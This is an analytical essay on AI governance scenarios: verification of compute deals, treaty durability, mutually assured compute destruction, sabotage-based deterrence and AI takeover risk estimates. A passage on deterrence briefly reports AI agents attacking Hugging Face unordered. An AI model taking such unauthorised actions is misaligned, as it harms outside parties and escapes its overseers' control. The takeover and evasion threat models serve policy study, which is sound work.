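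Plan A doesn't need the whole verification system on the first day. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the first deal as a crude stopgap that the parties improve later. Before signing, they would need a credible chip count, a right to inspect large sites and a way to confirm that those sites were not training new models. Satellites can help with the first two. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with public announcements and found inconsistencies. Images can show what a company has built, but not what it is running. If more precise verification tools were late, the parties could keep training switched off for longer, which would be expensive but safer than trusting untested checks.

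### False alarms, secrets and surveillance

Even good instruments produce evidence that people must interpret. Suppose 1,000 data centres are each checked automatically once a day, and one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm. Inspectors would have to investigate more than 30 false alarms a year, any of which a suspicious government might mistake for cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical signs. It recommends that both sides test the system for typical errors in advance and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end with a finding of either a fault or deliberate cheating.

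That procedure would help, but a committee can still split along national lines over what the evidence means. Friedman argues that the parties to this supposedly trustless system would still have to trust a good deal, including the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. His list is fair, although better tools could shorten it. The parties need to agree on rules for handling doubtful evidence before they sign, particularly when the final sanction is mutually assured compute destruction.

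Friedman also fears that inspectors would gather intelligence, and Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for a similar reason. Amodo would address this by letting the parties define a few narrow claims for outsiders to check, while companies withhold their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and customer data. Hashes suit this approach because the auditor sees original data only for the sample. Plan A also removes some of the secrets by publishing the research. The plan does much less for military work, and a general may reasonably object that even the amount of computing at a site reveals something.

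Ordinary people have a different worry, which is surveillance. One reader on the AI Futures Project blog finds real-time monitoring of all compute by the American and Chinese governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. The proposals are narrower than that. Plan A keeps customers' conversations private, and the MIRI draft leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP alone. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does. Technical limits on what inspectors can see protect people better than promises do, because two governments that share a monitoring system could later agree to use it for something else.

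Monitoring would also have to expand if training became more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halved every year. After ten years, a run of 10^21 FLOP would match one of 10^24 today, and a single H100 could finish it in about 23 days. To hold capability at today's limit, the authorities would have to ban runs a tenth the size of the smallest that the MIRI draft now monitors. Inspections that began modestly, at giant data centres, could extend to small laboratories and eventually to private computers.

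### If dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Efficiency gains also weaken the case for counting chips. With the same yearly halving, 500,000 hidden chips could do after nine years what the world's entire stock could do in 2029. Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the plan loses force if small clusters can train dangerous systems. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog expects new kinds of hardware to make this possible from about 2030 to 2035. That is speculative, and auditors could add the factories making such hardware to their list, but inspecting factories would not reveal better algorithms.

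A commenter on the AI Futures Project launch post argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres could not prevent this. He wants penalties for spreading new results, and Chinese and American officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replies that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so a cap on compute would slow that progress too. The second commenter gives no evidence for this figure, but if it is roughly right, chip counts will stay useful for a long time.

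Secrecy would cause its own verification problem. According to another reply, if each government had officials in the other's laboratories, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and the deal would survive only if both were too afraid of the AI to try. One of the scenario's authors adds that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to stricter rules if the political will appears.

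Publication has the opposite drawback, since covert projects can read everything that is published. The proposed response is to slow algorithmic research and let progress come mainly from more compute. *Additional research for Plan A* gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". If the legal stock of chips grows tenfold while a hidden stock stays the same size, the hidden share falls from 0.25 to 0.025 percent of the total.

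In a criticism reported in the same post, Tom Davidson calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use it for an intelligence explosion if the rules broke down. The post suggests a version of Plan A that mainly restricts compute and concedes that it would be easier to enforce. A commenter on the launch post thinks restricting the chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many futures, even if algorithmic research continued. The compute limit looks like the better choice for a first agreement, because inspectors can count chips with tools that mostly exist, while nobody has yet shown how to measure whether a rival is holding back its ideas. But any hidden chips would remain a larger share of the total, so the first count would have to be more accurate.

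## How long an agreement is expected to last

The AI Futures Project does not expect its own deal to be permanent. Friedman reports that the team estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He doesn't say how the team made the estimate or what it counted as serious impairment. The definition matters because inspectors who lose access for a year may get it back, but a government that leaves a deal seldom returns. The team has revised *AI 2040* since July 2026, so the estimate may have changed.

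If the risk is the same every year, a 48 percent chance of failure over ten years is 1 − 0.52^(1/10), or about 6.3 percent a year. At that rate, the deal has a 28 percent chance of failing within five years, 73 percent within twenty and 86 percent within thirty. Plan A depends on the deal holding from 2029 to 2040, and the chance of failure over those eleven years is 51 percent.

The yearly risk probably isn't constant, though. It could fall over time because the weak deals break first. Suppose half of deals are fragile, with a yearly risk of 16 percent, half are robust, with a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, and nobody can tell at signing which kind a deal is. The chance of failure within ten years is again about 48 percent. But a deal that has lasted ten years is probably robust, so its risk in the eleventh year is only about 4 percent. The chance that a deal fails within twenty years of signing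 is therefore 62 percent, compared with 73 percent if the yearly risk were constant.

It could also rise if the balance of power shifts, which is the problem of keeping promises that Fearon described. In the bargaining model with a risky race, China needs 23 percent of the benefits when its chance of winning is 30 percent, and 39 percent if that chance later rises to 50 percent. A deal that gave China 35 percent would therefore suit both governments at signing but stop suiting China some years later. Plan A causes this kind of shift because open research lets Chinese companies catch up. At least one new president would also have to keep the deal going before 2040, since a president who takes office in January 2029 must leave by January 2037.

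### The record of earlier agreements

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases his pessimism about long-lasting agreements on the American–Russian nuclear treaties and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, is a useful contrast.

| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet Union, then Russia) | 1994–2009 | It ran for its full fifteen years and expired |
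| New START (US and Russia) | 2011–2026 | Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018, with US participation | A new American president withdrew, although inspectors had found Iran keeping its main limits |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Members made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

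The two START treaties are the closest match to Plan A because two rivals gave up something they valued and inspected each other. Together they lasted about thirty years, with a fourteen-month gap between them. That record is less encouraging under the "seriously impaired" standard, since New START's inspections stopped in its tenth year, at first because of the pandemic, and never resumed.

At a yearly risk of 6.3 percent, fewer than three agreements in a hundred would last as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Some agreements clearly face a much lower risk, but this treaty requires little of the states that could most easily wreck it. Five powers may keep their weapons, and most of the other members either never wanted a bomb or had a powerful ally to protect them. Those members also get help with civilian nuclear power, which resembles Plan A's offer of shared benefits to smaller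 countries. Plan A, however, would put its heaviest restrictions on the two strongest countries in AI.

The history is therefore compatible with almost any lifespan between the Iran deal's two years and several decades, and it doesn't confirm the 48 percent. But it weakens the idea that good verification makes a deal last. Russia suspended New START during the war in Ukraine, and the United States left the Iran deal because a new president thought it was a bad bargain. In neither case had inspectors caught the other side in a decisive breach. In discussing Plan A, Friedman likewise argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation, but not why it should keep accepting that obligation as technology, leaders and relative power change.

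### Why a short-lived deal favours Plan A

Alexander calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and wants the two governments to get what they need from it within a decade or two. He also supports this deadline with an estimate that a covert project with the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In addition, better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns. Plan A therefore uses expert-level AIs to speed up alignment research.

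Under Plan S, the full halt, humans would have to do most of that work themselves. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives the scenario's two arguments against this plan. The first is that the halt will almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race will resume, possibly in a worse political climate. The second is that the longer the halt lasts, the more likely somebody is to secretly build superintelligence.

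A rough calculation shows how much depends on durability. Let h be the yearly risk that a deal breaks down, and let q be the chance that Plan A's own method, building expert-level AIs and relying on their research, ends in disaster. Suppose Plan A needs ten years and a halt needs thirty, and count any earlier breakdown as a failure. Then:

- Plan A succeeds with probability (1 − q)(1 − h)^10.
- The halt succeeds with probability (1 − h)^30.

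The halt is the better choice if (1 − h)^20 is greater than 1 − q.

| Chance q that Plan A's method ends in disaster | The halt is better if the yearly risk h is below |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.7 percent |

If an agreement has a 6.3 percent chance of breaking down each year, a ten-year deal has a 52 percent chance of lasting its full term, and a thirty-year halt has only a 14 percent chance. The halt is then the better choice only for someone who puts q, the chance that the ten-year deal's method ends in catastrophe even if the deal holds, above 73 percent. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A has roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Even if all of that risk came from the method and none from a breakdown, the yearly risk of breakdown would have to be below about 0.8 percent for the halt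 to be the better choice. The ten- and thirty-year terms are guesses, but Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research.

Nate Soares of MIRI is close to the other end of the table. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes on TheZvi, he calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that its plan would work as written. He expects people who do alignment research with AIs to settle on wrong answers. He thinks that such research, if done honestly, would probably show that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but he doubts people would listen. Someone who believes this has little use for expert-level AIs, however quickly they work. Soares still doesn't think trying Plan A would be fatal, because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to a halt.

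MIRI's draft treaty is such a halt. Scher and colleagues would keep it in place until people can develop superintelligence safely. They set no end date, so the treaty would have to last as long as the science takes. They propose building up to the treaty in stages.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project sympathises with Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because a halt would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. It thinks a deal has to keep making progress and give people some kind of benefit. This implies that h is higher for a halt than for Plan A, which is plausible because a government that gains nothing from a treaty will be quicker to leave it. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that AI frozen at today's level would still change the world over the following twenty years as much as the internet did, so a halt would have some benefits to share.

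Supporters of a halt could also make it harder to reverse. If both countries dismantled their advanced chip factories and the machines used in them, either country would have to rebuild the industry first if it abandoned the deal. But dismantling the factories would seriously harm other users of advanced chips, and it would make any chips hidden by a covert project more valuable.

The choice between the plans is not entirely sharp, because Plan A could turn into a long halt. It allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved when AIs reach the level of top experts. That halt would have all the problems of keeping any long halt going, but with more capable AIs and far more chips in the world.

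### The compute that piles up

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson, who had raised the problem in comments on a draft of the scenario, calculates how much those extra chips would speed up a later race. Plan A holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Each hundredfold increase therefore makes it about 25 times faster, and the two together about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without Plan A would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

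The second figure is a large extrapolation because it applies one ratio across a ten-thousandfold increase. Kokotajlo himself described a milder danger, telling 80,000 Hours that a race after a breakdown might have ten or a hundred times as much compute as it would have had otherwise. By the same ratio, that race would be 5 to 25 times faster, which would still leave governments very little time to react.

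Unused algorithms add to the problem. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the Consortium, through which member countries set rules, decides which are too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could start using all the banned algorithms at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute to try this also grows through the 2030s. Any of them that fears another is about to try has a reason to go first, so the build-up makes a breakdown both more likely and worse.

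How much this counts against Plan A depends on what would have happened without it. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster hardly matters. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A might create the danger it is meant to avoid.

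The scenario accepts the danger because it treats compute as the safer way to make AI more capable. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, argues that building more compute is good so long as countries are coordinating and prepare in advance for a breakdown. Davidson partly agrees, because with plenty of compute, companies can run huge models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in a form nobody can follow.

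Davidson still leans towards the reverse order, in which governments ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, because that choice is easy to undo. If software proved more dangerous, the countries could start building data centres again, though this would take a while. If they had started with data centres and couldn't police them, they would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world. The main drawback of his order is losing the safety advantage of compute. Software also leaks to covert projects, which he would counter with better security and algorithms that only work at a large scale. He isn't sure which order is safer. If the deal has an even chance of failing within about ten years, his preference for reversible steps looks sound, at least until someone has shown that countries really would destroy their data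 centres.

### Whether anyone would destroy the data centres

Plan A's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to return the world to roughly where it stood before the deal, so that nobody can race with the compute built since. The United States puts nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and the chips in them keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. If China detects a breach, it stops the messages and destroys the sites. Chinese data centres in Canada depend on the United States in the same way. Chip factories and robots must be equally vulnerable, since a country that kept them could soon rebuild. Both sides agree to this threat in advance, unlike the sabotage that some strategists expect between rivals with no agreement.

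Davidson asks whether the victim of a breach could act in time. If an intelligence explosion takes a day or two, an alarm that takes several days to confirm comes too late. A cheat could also copy its new models elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed, land troops to defend the data centres, or have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism. Enforcement is harder with more countries. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's, and neither power could stop Europe without the other.

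He worries most that the victim of a violation might not want to respond. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter the victim from punishing the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American compute and lose its own in return, or it could leave both countries' compute intact and join the race. The first choice would wreck most of both economies and wouldn't stop an American project that had already copied its models.

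Carrying out the threat would also leave China further behind. In the scenario's figures for 2040, as Davidson gives them, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps a reserve that is safe from destruction and about as large as its stock before the deal. The United States holds 80 percent of these reserves and China holds 8 percent. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. The United States would gain relative to China, which makes the American threat considerably more believable than the Chinese one.

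Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. That would deal with the human hesitation that may make the threat less credible, but it would make false alarms far more dangerous. At the error rate assumed earlier, daily checks on 1,000 data centres would raise about 36 false alarms a year. If the system mistook one in a thousand of those alarms for a real breach, the chance of it destroying the data centres by accident would be about 3.6 percent a year, more than half of the total yearly risk implied by the 48 percent estimate.

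Friedman thinks the arrangement would invite pre-emption, seizure and sabotage, because owners of exposed data centres would be under pressure to use them before losing them. But a first strike would gain less than it would in a nuclear war. Destroying a missile silo removes the enemy's means of retaliation, whereas destroying American data centres in Mongolia would not stop the United States from cutting off Chinese ones in Canada. A government that expects to lose its compute anyway would still feel the pressure, and its best use for the chips in the remaining hours might be to start the intelligence explosion that the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

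The essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments also raise a problem with evidence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would see it. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Leaders who understood this would doubt that anyone would destroy data centres over a real breach, and would worry more that someone might do so for another reason. A government in the middle of a trade war or a crisis over Taiwan would be able to cripple its rival's economy. The essay's author also imagines Chinese leaders refusing to sign because an unstable American president might do this on a whim. Kokotajlo presents it as an advantage that destroying remote data centres would kill few people. That is an advantage compared with war, but it also makes such an attack easier to threaten in an ordinary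 dispute.

### Settling disputes short of destruction

Most disagreements under Plan A would be about what the rules should allow, not about cheating. In the scenario, for example, Chinese regulators approve of AI that keeps learning after release, while American regulators want to ban it. In the July 2026 text, practices end up banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure and could amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally narrow the room for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes is meant to do, whereas Plan A gives both sides better information and then lets them threaten each other.

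Its author doubts the gap is an oversight. An agreement with only two main parties needs a tie-breaker, and any that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. If other countries had the deciding votes, both powers would fear being outvoted.

One of the scenario's authors defended the loose design as still better than the present. The essay's author replied that a leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a diffuse, uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, a rival able to use the switch. Such a leader would want to know what happens before anyone uses it.

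Past arms control offers some support for the scenario's position. The START treaties had no judge and no tie-breaking vote. Each had a joint commission where officials from the two countries discussed complaints in private, and this worked tolerably for years. But those treaties fixed their main limits in advance. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and the commission mostly dealt with how to apply those rules. Under Plan A, the parties would have to decide repeatedly which kinds of AI are too dangerous, which is the agreement's central question.

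The Iran deal had a detailed procedure for handling complaints, with a timetable for taking them from officials to ministers and then to the UN Security Council, where sanctions could return. The United States left the deal anyway. A procedure can keep an honest disagreement from growing into a crisis, but it can't make a government stay in an agreement it no longer wants.

Friedman would include outside arbitration and withdrawal periods. A simpler addition would be a rule for what happens during a dispute. Plan A already raises its capability ceiling only when both governments agree. If the same default applied to new training methods, a contested method would stay prohibited until both sides accepted it, without the need for a tie-breaker or a threat. Each government could abuse that veto by blocking a harmless method to win a concession elsewhere. That would slow AI development and frustrate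 everyone, but no data centres would be destroyed.

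## What scenarios propose when no agreement is possible

In *AI 2040*, the president who takes office in 2029 could also decide against a deal, and the AI Futures Project wrote short scenarios for three alternatives. Under Plan B the United States obstructs China's AI programme to gain time. Under Plan C it spends some of its lead on safety, and under Plan D it races. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a president could choose any of these from the start or fall back on it after talks failed. None of the three scenarios contains a deal, because the United States won't let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable.

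In the scenario, feasibility therefore depends mainly on Washington. The verified deals in Plan A and Plan S (the full halt) both require American consent to inspection. Readers who doubt that any president would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres have reason to expect Plan B, C or D, however reasonable Beijing is.

### Plans B, C and D

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, summarises the short scenarios as they stood on 4 October 2026. In Plan B, the president announces a coalition whose members get access to frontier AI, and treats everybody else as an adversary. The government merges the big companies' staff, compute and algorithms into one project under the president's ultimate control. This is close to the government takeover that a reader of the AI Futures Project launch post found missing from the options. Other governments ask how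 they can check on the Americans and get no good answer. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president can either hand control to the AIs or move closer to war. The scenario suggests that a well-run Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but warns that a government could carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

In Plan C, the president spends a year negotiating with companies and other governments. Middle powers such as Britain, India and Japan push hard for a deal, but the talks fail over inspections. The leading American company pauses just before fully automating its research, but only until its competitors start to catch up. The companies then tell the president that they can devote 20 percent of their compute to safety and still move faster than China, and the automation goes ahead.

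Plan D has only light regulation and a policy of beating China. AI systems take over coding in early 2030, and superintelligence follows about a year later.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. In the table, "AI takeover" means AIs with goals nobody intended seize power. The last column gives the range of odds that five authors gave.

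| Plan | Why there is no deal | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The US refuses inspection and tries to hold China back | 2–3 years | 50 percent | 8–15 percent |
| C+ (Plan C with domestic regulation) | As in Plan C | 1.5 years | 45 percent | 8–25 percent |
| C | The US refuses inspection after a year of talks | 1.1 years | 40 percent | 10–20 percent |
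| D | The US puts beating China first | 1 year | 25 percent | 25–50 percent |

For Plan A, Lifland gives about six years and a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. He has little confidence in the exact figures, and his co-authors disagree widely. Kokotajlo and Larsen put the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 70 percent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20 percent. By Greenblatt's estimate, much less is lost if a deal proves impossible. All five rated Plan D the most likely course, although the estimates include one of 30 percent from Kokotajlo, who cut it to 20 percent after the attack on Hugging Face.

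Lifland's figures can also show when it is worth trying for a deal first. Suppose a president could adopt Plan C+ at once, with a 45 percent chance of avoiding a takeover. If failed talks would leave that option open, trying for a deal would not lower that chance. But if failed talks took so long that the country ended up in Plan D, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of a deal were above (45 − 25)/(72 − 25), or about 43 percent. Regulating at home first, as Kokotajlo now prefers, would avoid most of this loss, since the country would already be following Plan C+ when the talks ended.

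Greenblatt (2025) had already used the letters A to E for a scale of political will. His Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and in Plan C the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. His Plan D is bleaker than the one in *AI 2040*, because hardly anyone in power cares and a small team inside a company has only limited compute. In Plan E almost nobody tries. He estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Unlike the president's decision in 2029, his scale includes a company's own staff, who can still make the outcome somewhat better or worse even if both governments refuse to act.

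### What a lead is for

Plans B and C both depend on having a lead and using it well. The pseudonymous essayist gwern asks what the winner of an arms race should do next. He gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who urged the United States to bomb the Soviet Union before losing its nuclear advantage. This would at least have been a way to keep nuclear supremacy, but the United States was never going to do it. If a country reaches advanced AI first and asks its AIs how to stay safe, they may suggest only options its leaders have already refused to carry out.

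Sabotage in Plan B gains the United States one or two years compared with Plan D, but the president still has to choose between trusting the AIs and risking a war. Supporters of a lead can answer that they want the extra research time, not victory. By Lifland's figures, that time is valuable, because Plan B has twice Plan D's chance of avoiding a takeover. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Soares does, that research done with AIs will probably settle on wrong answers.

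Anthropic also built its two scenarios for 2028 around an American lead. Companies have a stake in this framing, as Transformer points out in its account of how the industry promoted the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement declaring that "America Must Win the AI War". That stake doesn't make a scenario wrong, but a company that recommends a lead should also say what would make it stop. Otherwise, its advice is hard to tell apart from Plan D.

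### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could start by spying, then secretly interfere with training runs, then attack data centres with cyberweapons, and bomb them as a last resort. Because each government knows this, none of them makes the bid.

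Deterrence and Plan B both involve sabotage, but in Plan B the United States uses it to extend its lead, while deterrence is meant to stop anyone from getting far enough ahead to dominate. Deterrence also requires no signed agreement, so it could work between governments that would never agree on inspections.

The main objection is that a government can't reliably tell when to act, because AI research advances gradually inside private buildings and an important new algorithm may leave no outward sign. A government could strike an ordinary commercial project by mistake or wait too long. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that frontier projects are too big and leaky to hide from a capable intelligence service. They also argue that a threat can make a rival cautious even if nobody has announced exactly what would trigger it.

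The reply is fairly convincing for now. Kokotajlo himself assumes that Chinese spies are inside all the American AI companies. But it will become less convincing as companies automate their research, because they'll need fewer people who might talk. Accidents are also a problem. Nobody at OpenAI ordered its agents to attack Hugging Face, and if the agents had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, Beijing could easily have taken the break-in for the first step in an American campaign.

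Deterrence could also make a treaty easier to reach. In the first row of the earlier bargaining model, racing was worth 0.49 to the United States and 0.21 to China, and both would accept an American share between 0.54 and 0.77. If the prospect of sabotage made racing worth 30 percent less for each, they would accept any share between 0.38 and 0.84. This assumes the threat frightens both governments equally and doesn't start a war. If China alone could see into the other side's projects, the threat would reduce the value of racing mainly for the United States, and China could ask for better terms.

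### Four pathways and ten endings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, treats sabotage as one of four pathways. In the "light-touch" pathway, governments leave the companies largely alone, as in Plan D. In the "US national project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development everywhere. In the "threat of sabotage", countries hold each other back by force. In the fourth, governments first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and later use it for a coordinated halt.

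Barnett and Scher consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but the last of their options. These options are much like those in *AI 2040*, but Barnett and Scher see less value in a second-best choice because they expect alignment to be so hard. A two-year lead would help little if alignment research needs twenty years. They still support a halt despite the lack of political will in 2025, and they recommend building the off switch now so that governments could use it if they changed their minds.

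Other exercises plan for several possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five scenarios with two endings each. They include a plateau in AI's abilities, a growing concentration of power in companies, a contest between states and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. *The future of AI*, which introduces them, suggests that policymakers test each policy against the whole set and keep those that work across it. A treaty that caps training would matter a great deal in the rapid takeoff but would restrain little after a plateau. Better knowledge of where the large data centres are would be useful in most of the futures, including those where states never reach any agreement.

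A government can't use a set of scenarios like this to decide which of two good policies to fund first, because that depends on how likely each future is. Comparing policies across the set also tends to favour cheap measures that do some good in every scenario. Plan A would score badly in such a comparison, because its enormous costs are justified only if superintelligence is near.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, sorts futures by whether AI progress is fast, whether a follower can easily catch up, and whether China is really racing. Yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, though the essay encourages policymakers to think in probabilities. For example, if China invests only partially, it becomes more likely to follow close behind or even close the gap unexpectedly. Tighter American export controls also change the odds by making it harder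 to catch up, and how hard that looks affects whether Beijing decides to race at all.

The three questions help show when the plans in *AI 2040* make sense. If progress is fast, copying is hard and China isn't racing, the United States can slow down on its own at little risk, and Plan C has smaller downsides than its critics fear. If progress is fast, copying is easy and China is racing, the United States has hardly any lead to give up, so the remaining options are a deal, sabotage or a race. If progress is slow, governments have time to wait for better information. None of the essay's three questions is about an agreement, which is a real omission because a credible offer from Washington might influence whether China races.

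The last column of this table is an inference from each exercise's reasoning.

| Exercise | What it assumes about an agreement | What it recommends | What would change its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*, short scenarios | The US refuses inspection, so there is no deal | Try for Plan A; Plans B and C are poor fallbacks, and D is the worst of the three | Good evidence that alignment is easy, or that failed talks would use up the lead |
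| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | States can halt AI together if they first build the means | Build an off switch, then halt | Evidence that researchers can make superintelligence safe within the time a lead buys |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals can restrain each other without signing anything | Deter bids for dominance by threatening sabotage | Evidence that states can't detect or stop a dangerous project in time |
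| CFG | An agreement exists in some futures and not in others | Test policies against every scenario | Strong evidence that one future is much likelier than the rest |
| *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Leaves it open | Plan for several futures and update the odds | Clear answers about the pace of progress, copying or China's intentions |

### The gradual route

Governments that can't agree on Plan A could still agree on something smaller. They could notify each other before starting a very large training run or opening a big data centre. They could keep a hotline for incidents, compare how they test models, and let inspectors into one or two sites. The 2026 dialogue between Washington and Beijing already covers incidents and may soon cover testing.

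The best precedent for building up in this way comes from Europe, where notice of military exercises led to inspections and then to limits on weapons. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made notice compulsory at a lower threshold and let states inspect each other's exercises, which the host state could not refuse. In 1990 a treaty capped the number of tanks, artillery pieces and aircraft that each alliance could keep in Europe, with extensive inspections.

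However, the sequence took fifteen years, and most of the progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Before that, a decade of notifications had produced very little. The early steps may have helped mainly by giving officials rules and habits that they could use quickly once a leader wanted more. If so, small steps do little to create political will.

Greenblatt is more hopeful. In a comment that TheZvi quotes, he writes that badly done versions of Plan A "can bootstrap into better ones". For example, inspectors could learn what they can and can't detect, and companies could find out whether monitoring exposes their secrets. Each government could also gain officials whose careers depend on the arrangement and who would argue for keeping it.

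The argument against small steps is that leaders may stop there. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American and Soviet tests underground, which removed the fallout that had alarmed the public. The United States carried out roughly two thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing. A hotline for AI incidents could have a similar effect if it let two presidents tell worried voters that they had dealt with the problem.

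Small steps can make a far-reaching agreement easier to verify while also reducing public pressure for one. Suppose, using two links from the chain of probabilities at the start, that there is a 30 percent chance that leaders want such an agreement and a 40 percent chance that they could then verify it. The chance of both is 12 percent. If small steps raised the second figure to 60 percent but calmed the public enough to cut the first to 20 percent, the result would still be 12 percent, even after years of diplomacy. The balance between these effects depends on which steps are taken. Pilot inspections improve verification a lot and attract little news coverage, so they are less likely to calm the public than a summit declaration, which attracts more coverage but adds little to verification.

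A fixed end goal would also help. Friedman's version of the gradual route leaves Plan A as a distant possibility, so governments could stop at any point without breaking a promise. Scher and colleagues also want to proceed in stages, but they have already drafted the final treaty. A government that joined the first stage would know what it was working towards, and others could hold it to that, though some governments might refuse to join for that reason.

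A coalition could grow by adding members instead of tightening its rules. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes that countries adopt rules for frontier AI at home and that an international agency certify them. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also carry out the largest training runs together through a public-private partnership. Access to chips is the main reward for joining, so the plan can start before every government fears superintelligence.

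This approach works only as long as outsiders can't get chips of similar quality elsewhere, and China is trying hard to make its own. Countries outside the group could also keep improving their algorithms until they needed fewer chips. A joint allied project might look to Beijing much like the coalition in Plan B, in which case Beijing could respond with sabotage. Belfield argues, however, that a joint project would be less adversarial than one run by a single state.

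Inspection is the only small step that addresses the issue on which the talks fail in *AI 2040*. Two governments could exchange notifications and test results for years without learning whether the United States would ever admit Chinese inspectors. They could find out fairly soon, and at very little cost, through a pilot at one American and one Chinese data centre with no secret models on site. If Washington refused even that, its refusal would be a good reason to put more effort into the fallback plans.

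## What players do in tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, someone playing the American government has to decide, often in a hurry, whether to admit Chinese inspectors, for example. In a written scenario, the writer makes that decision based on what they expect the government to do. Exercises therefore provide some evidence about choices that written scenarios assume. But the players are seldom the people who would make those choices in reality, and the rules make some choices easier than others.

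### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, players are split between the American and Chinese sides and usually play until someone can build extremely advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two for the governments and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

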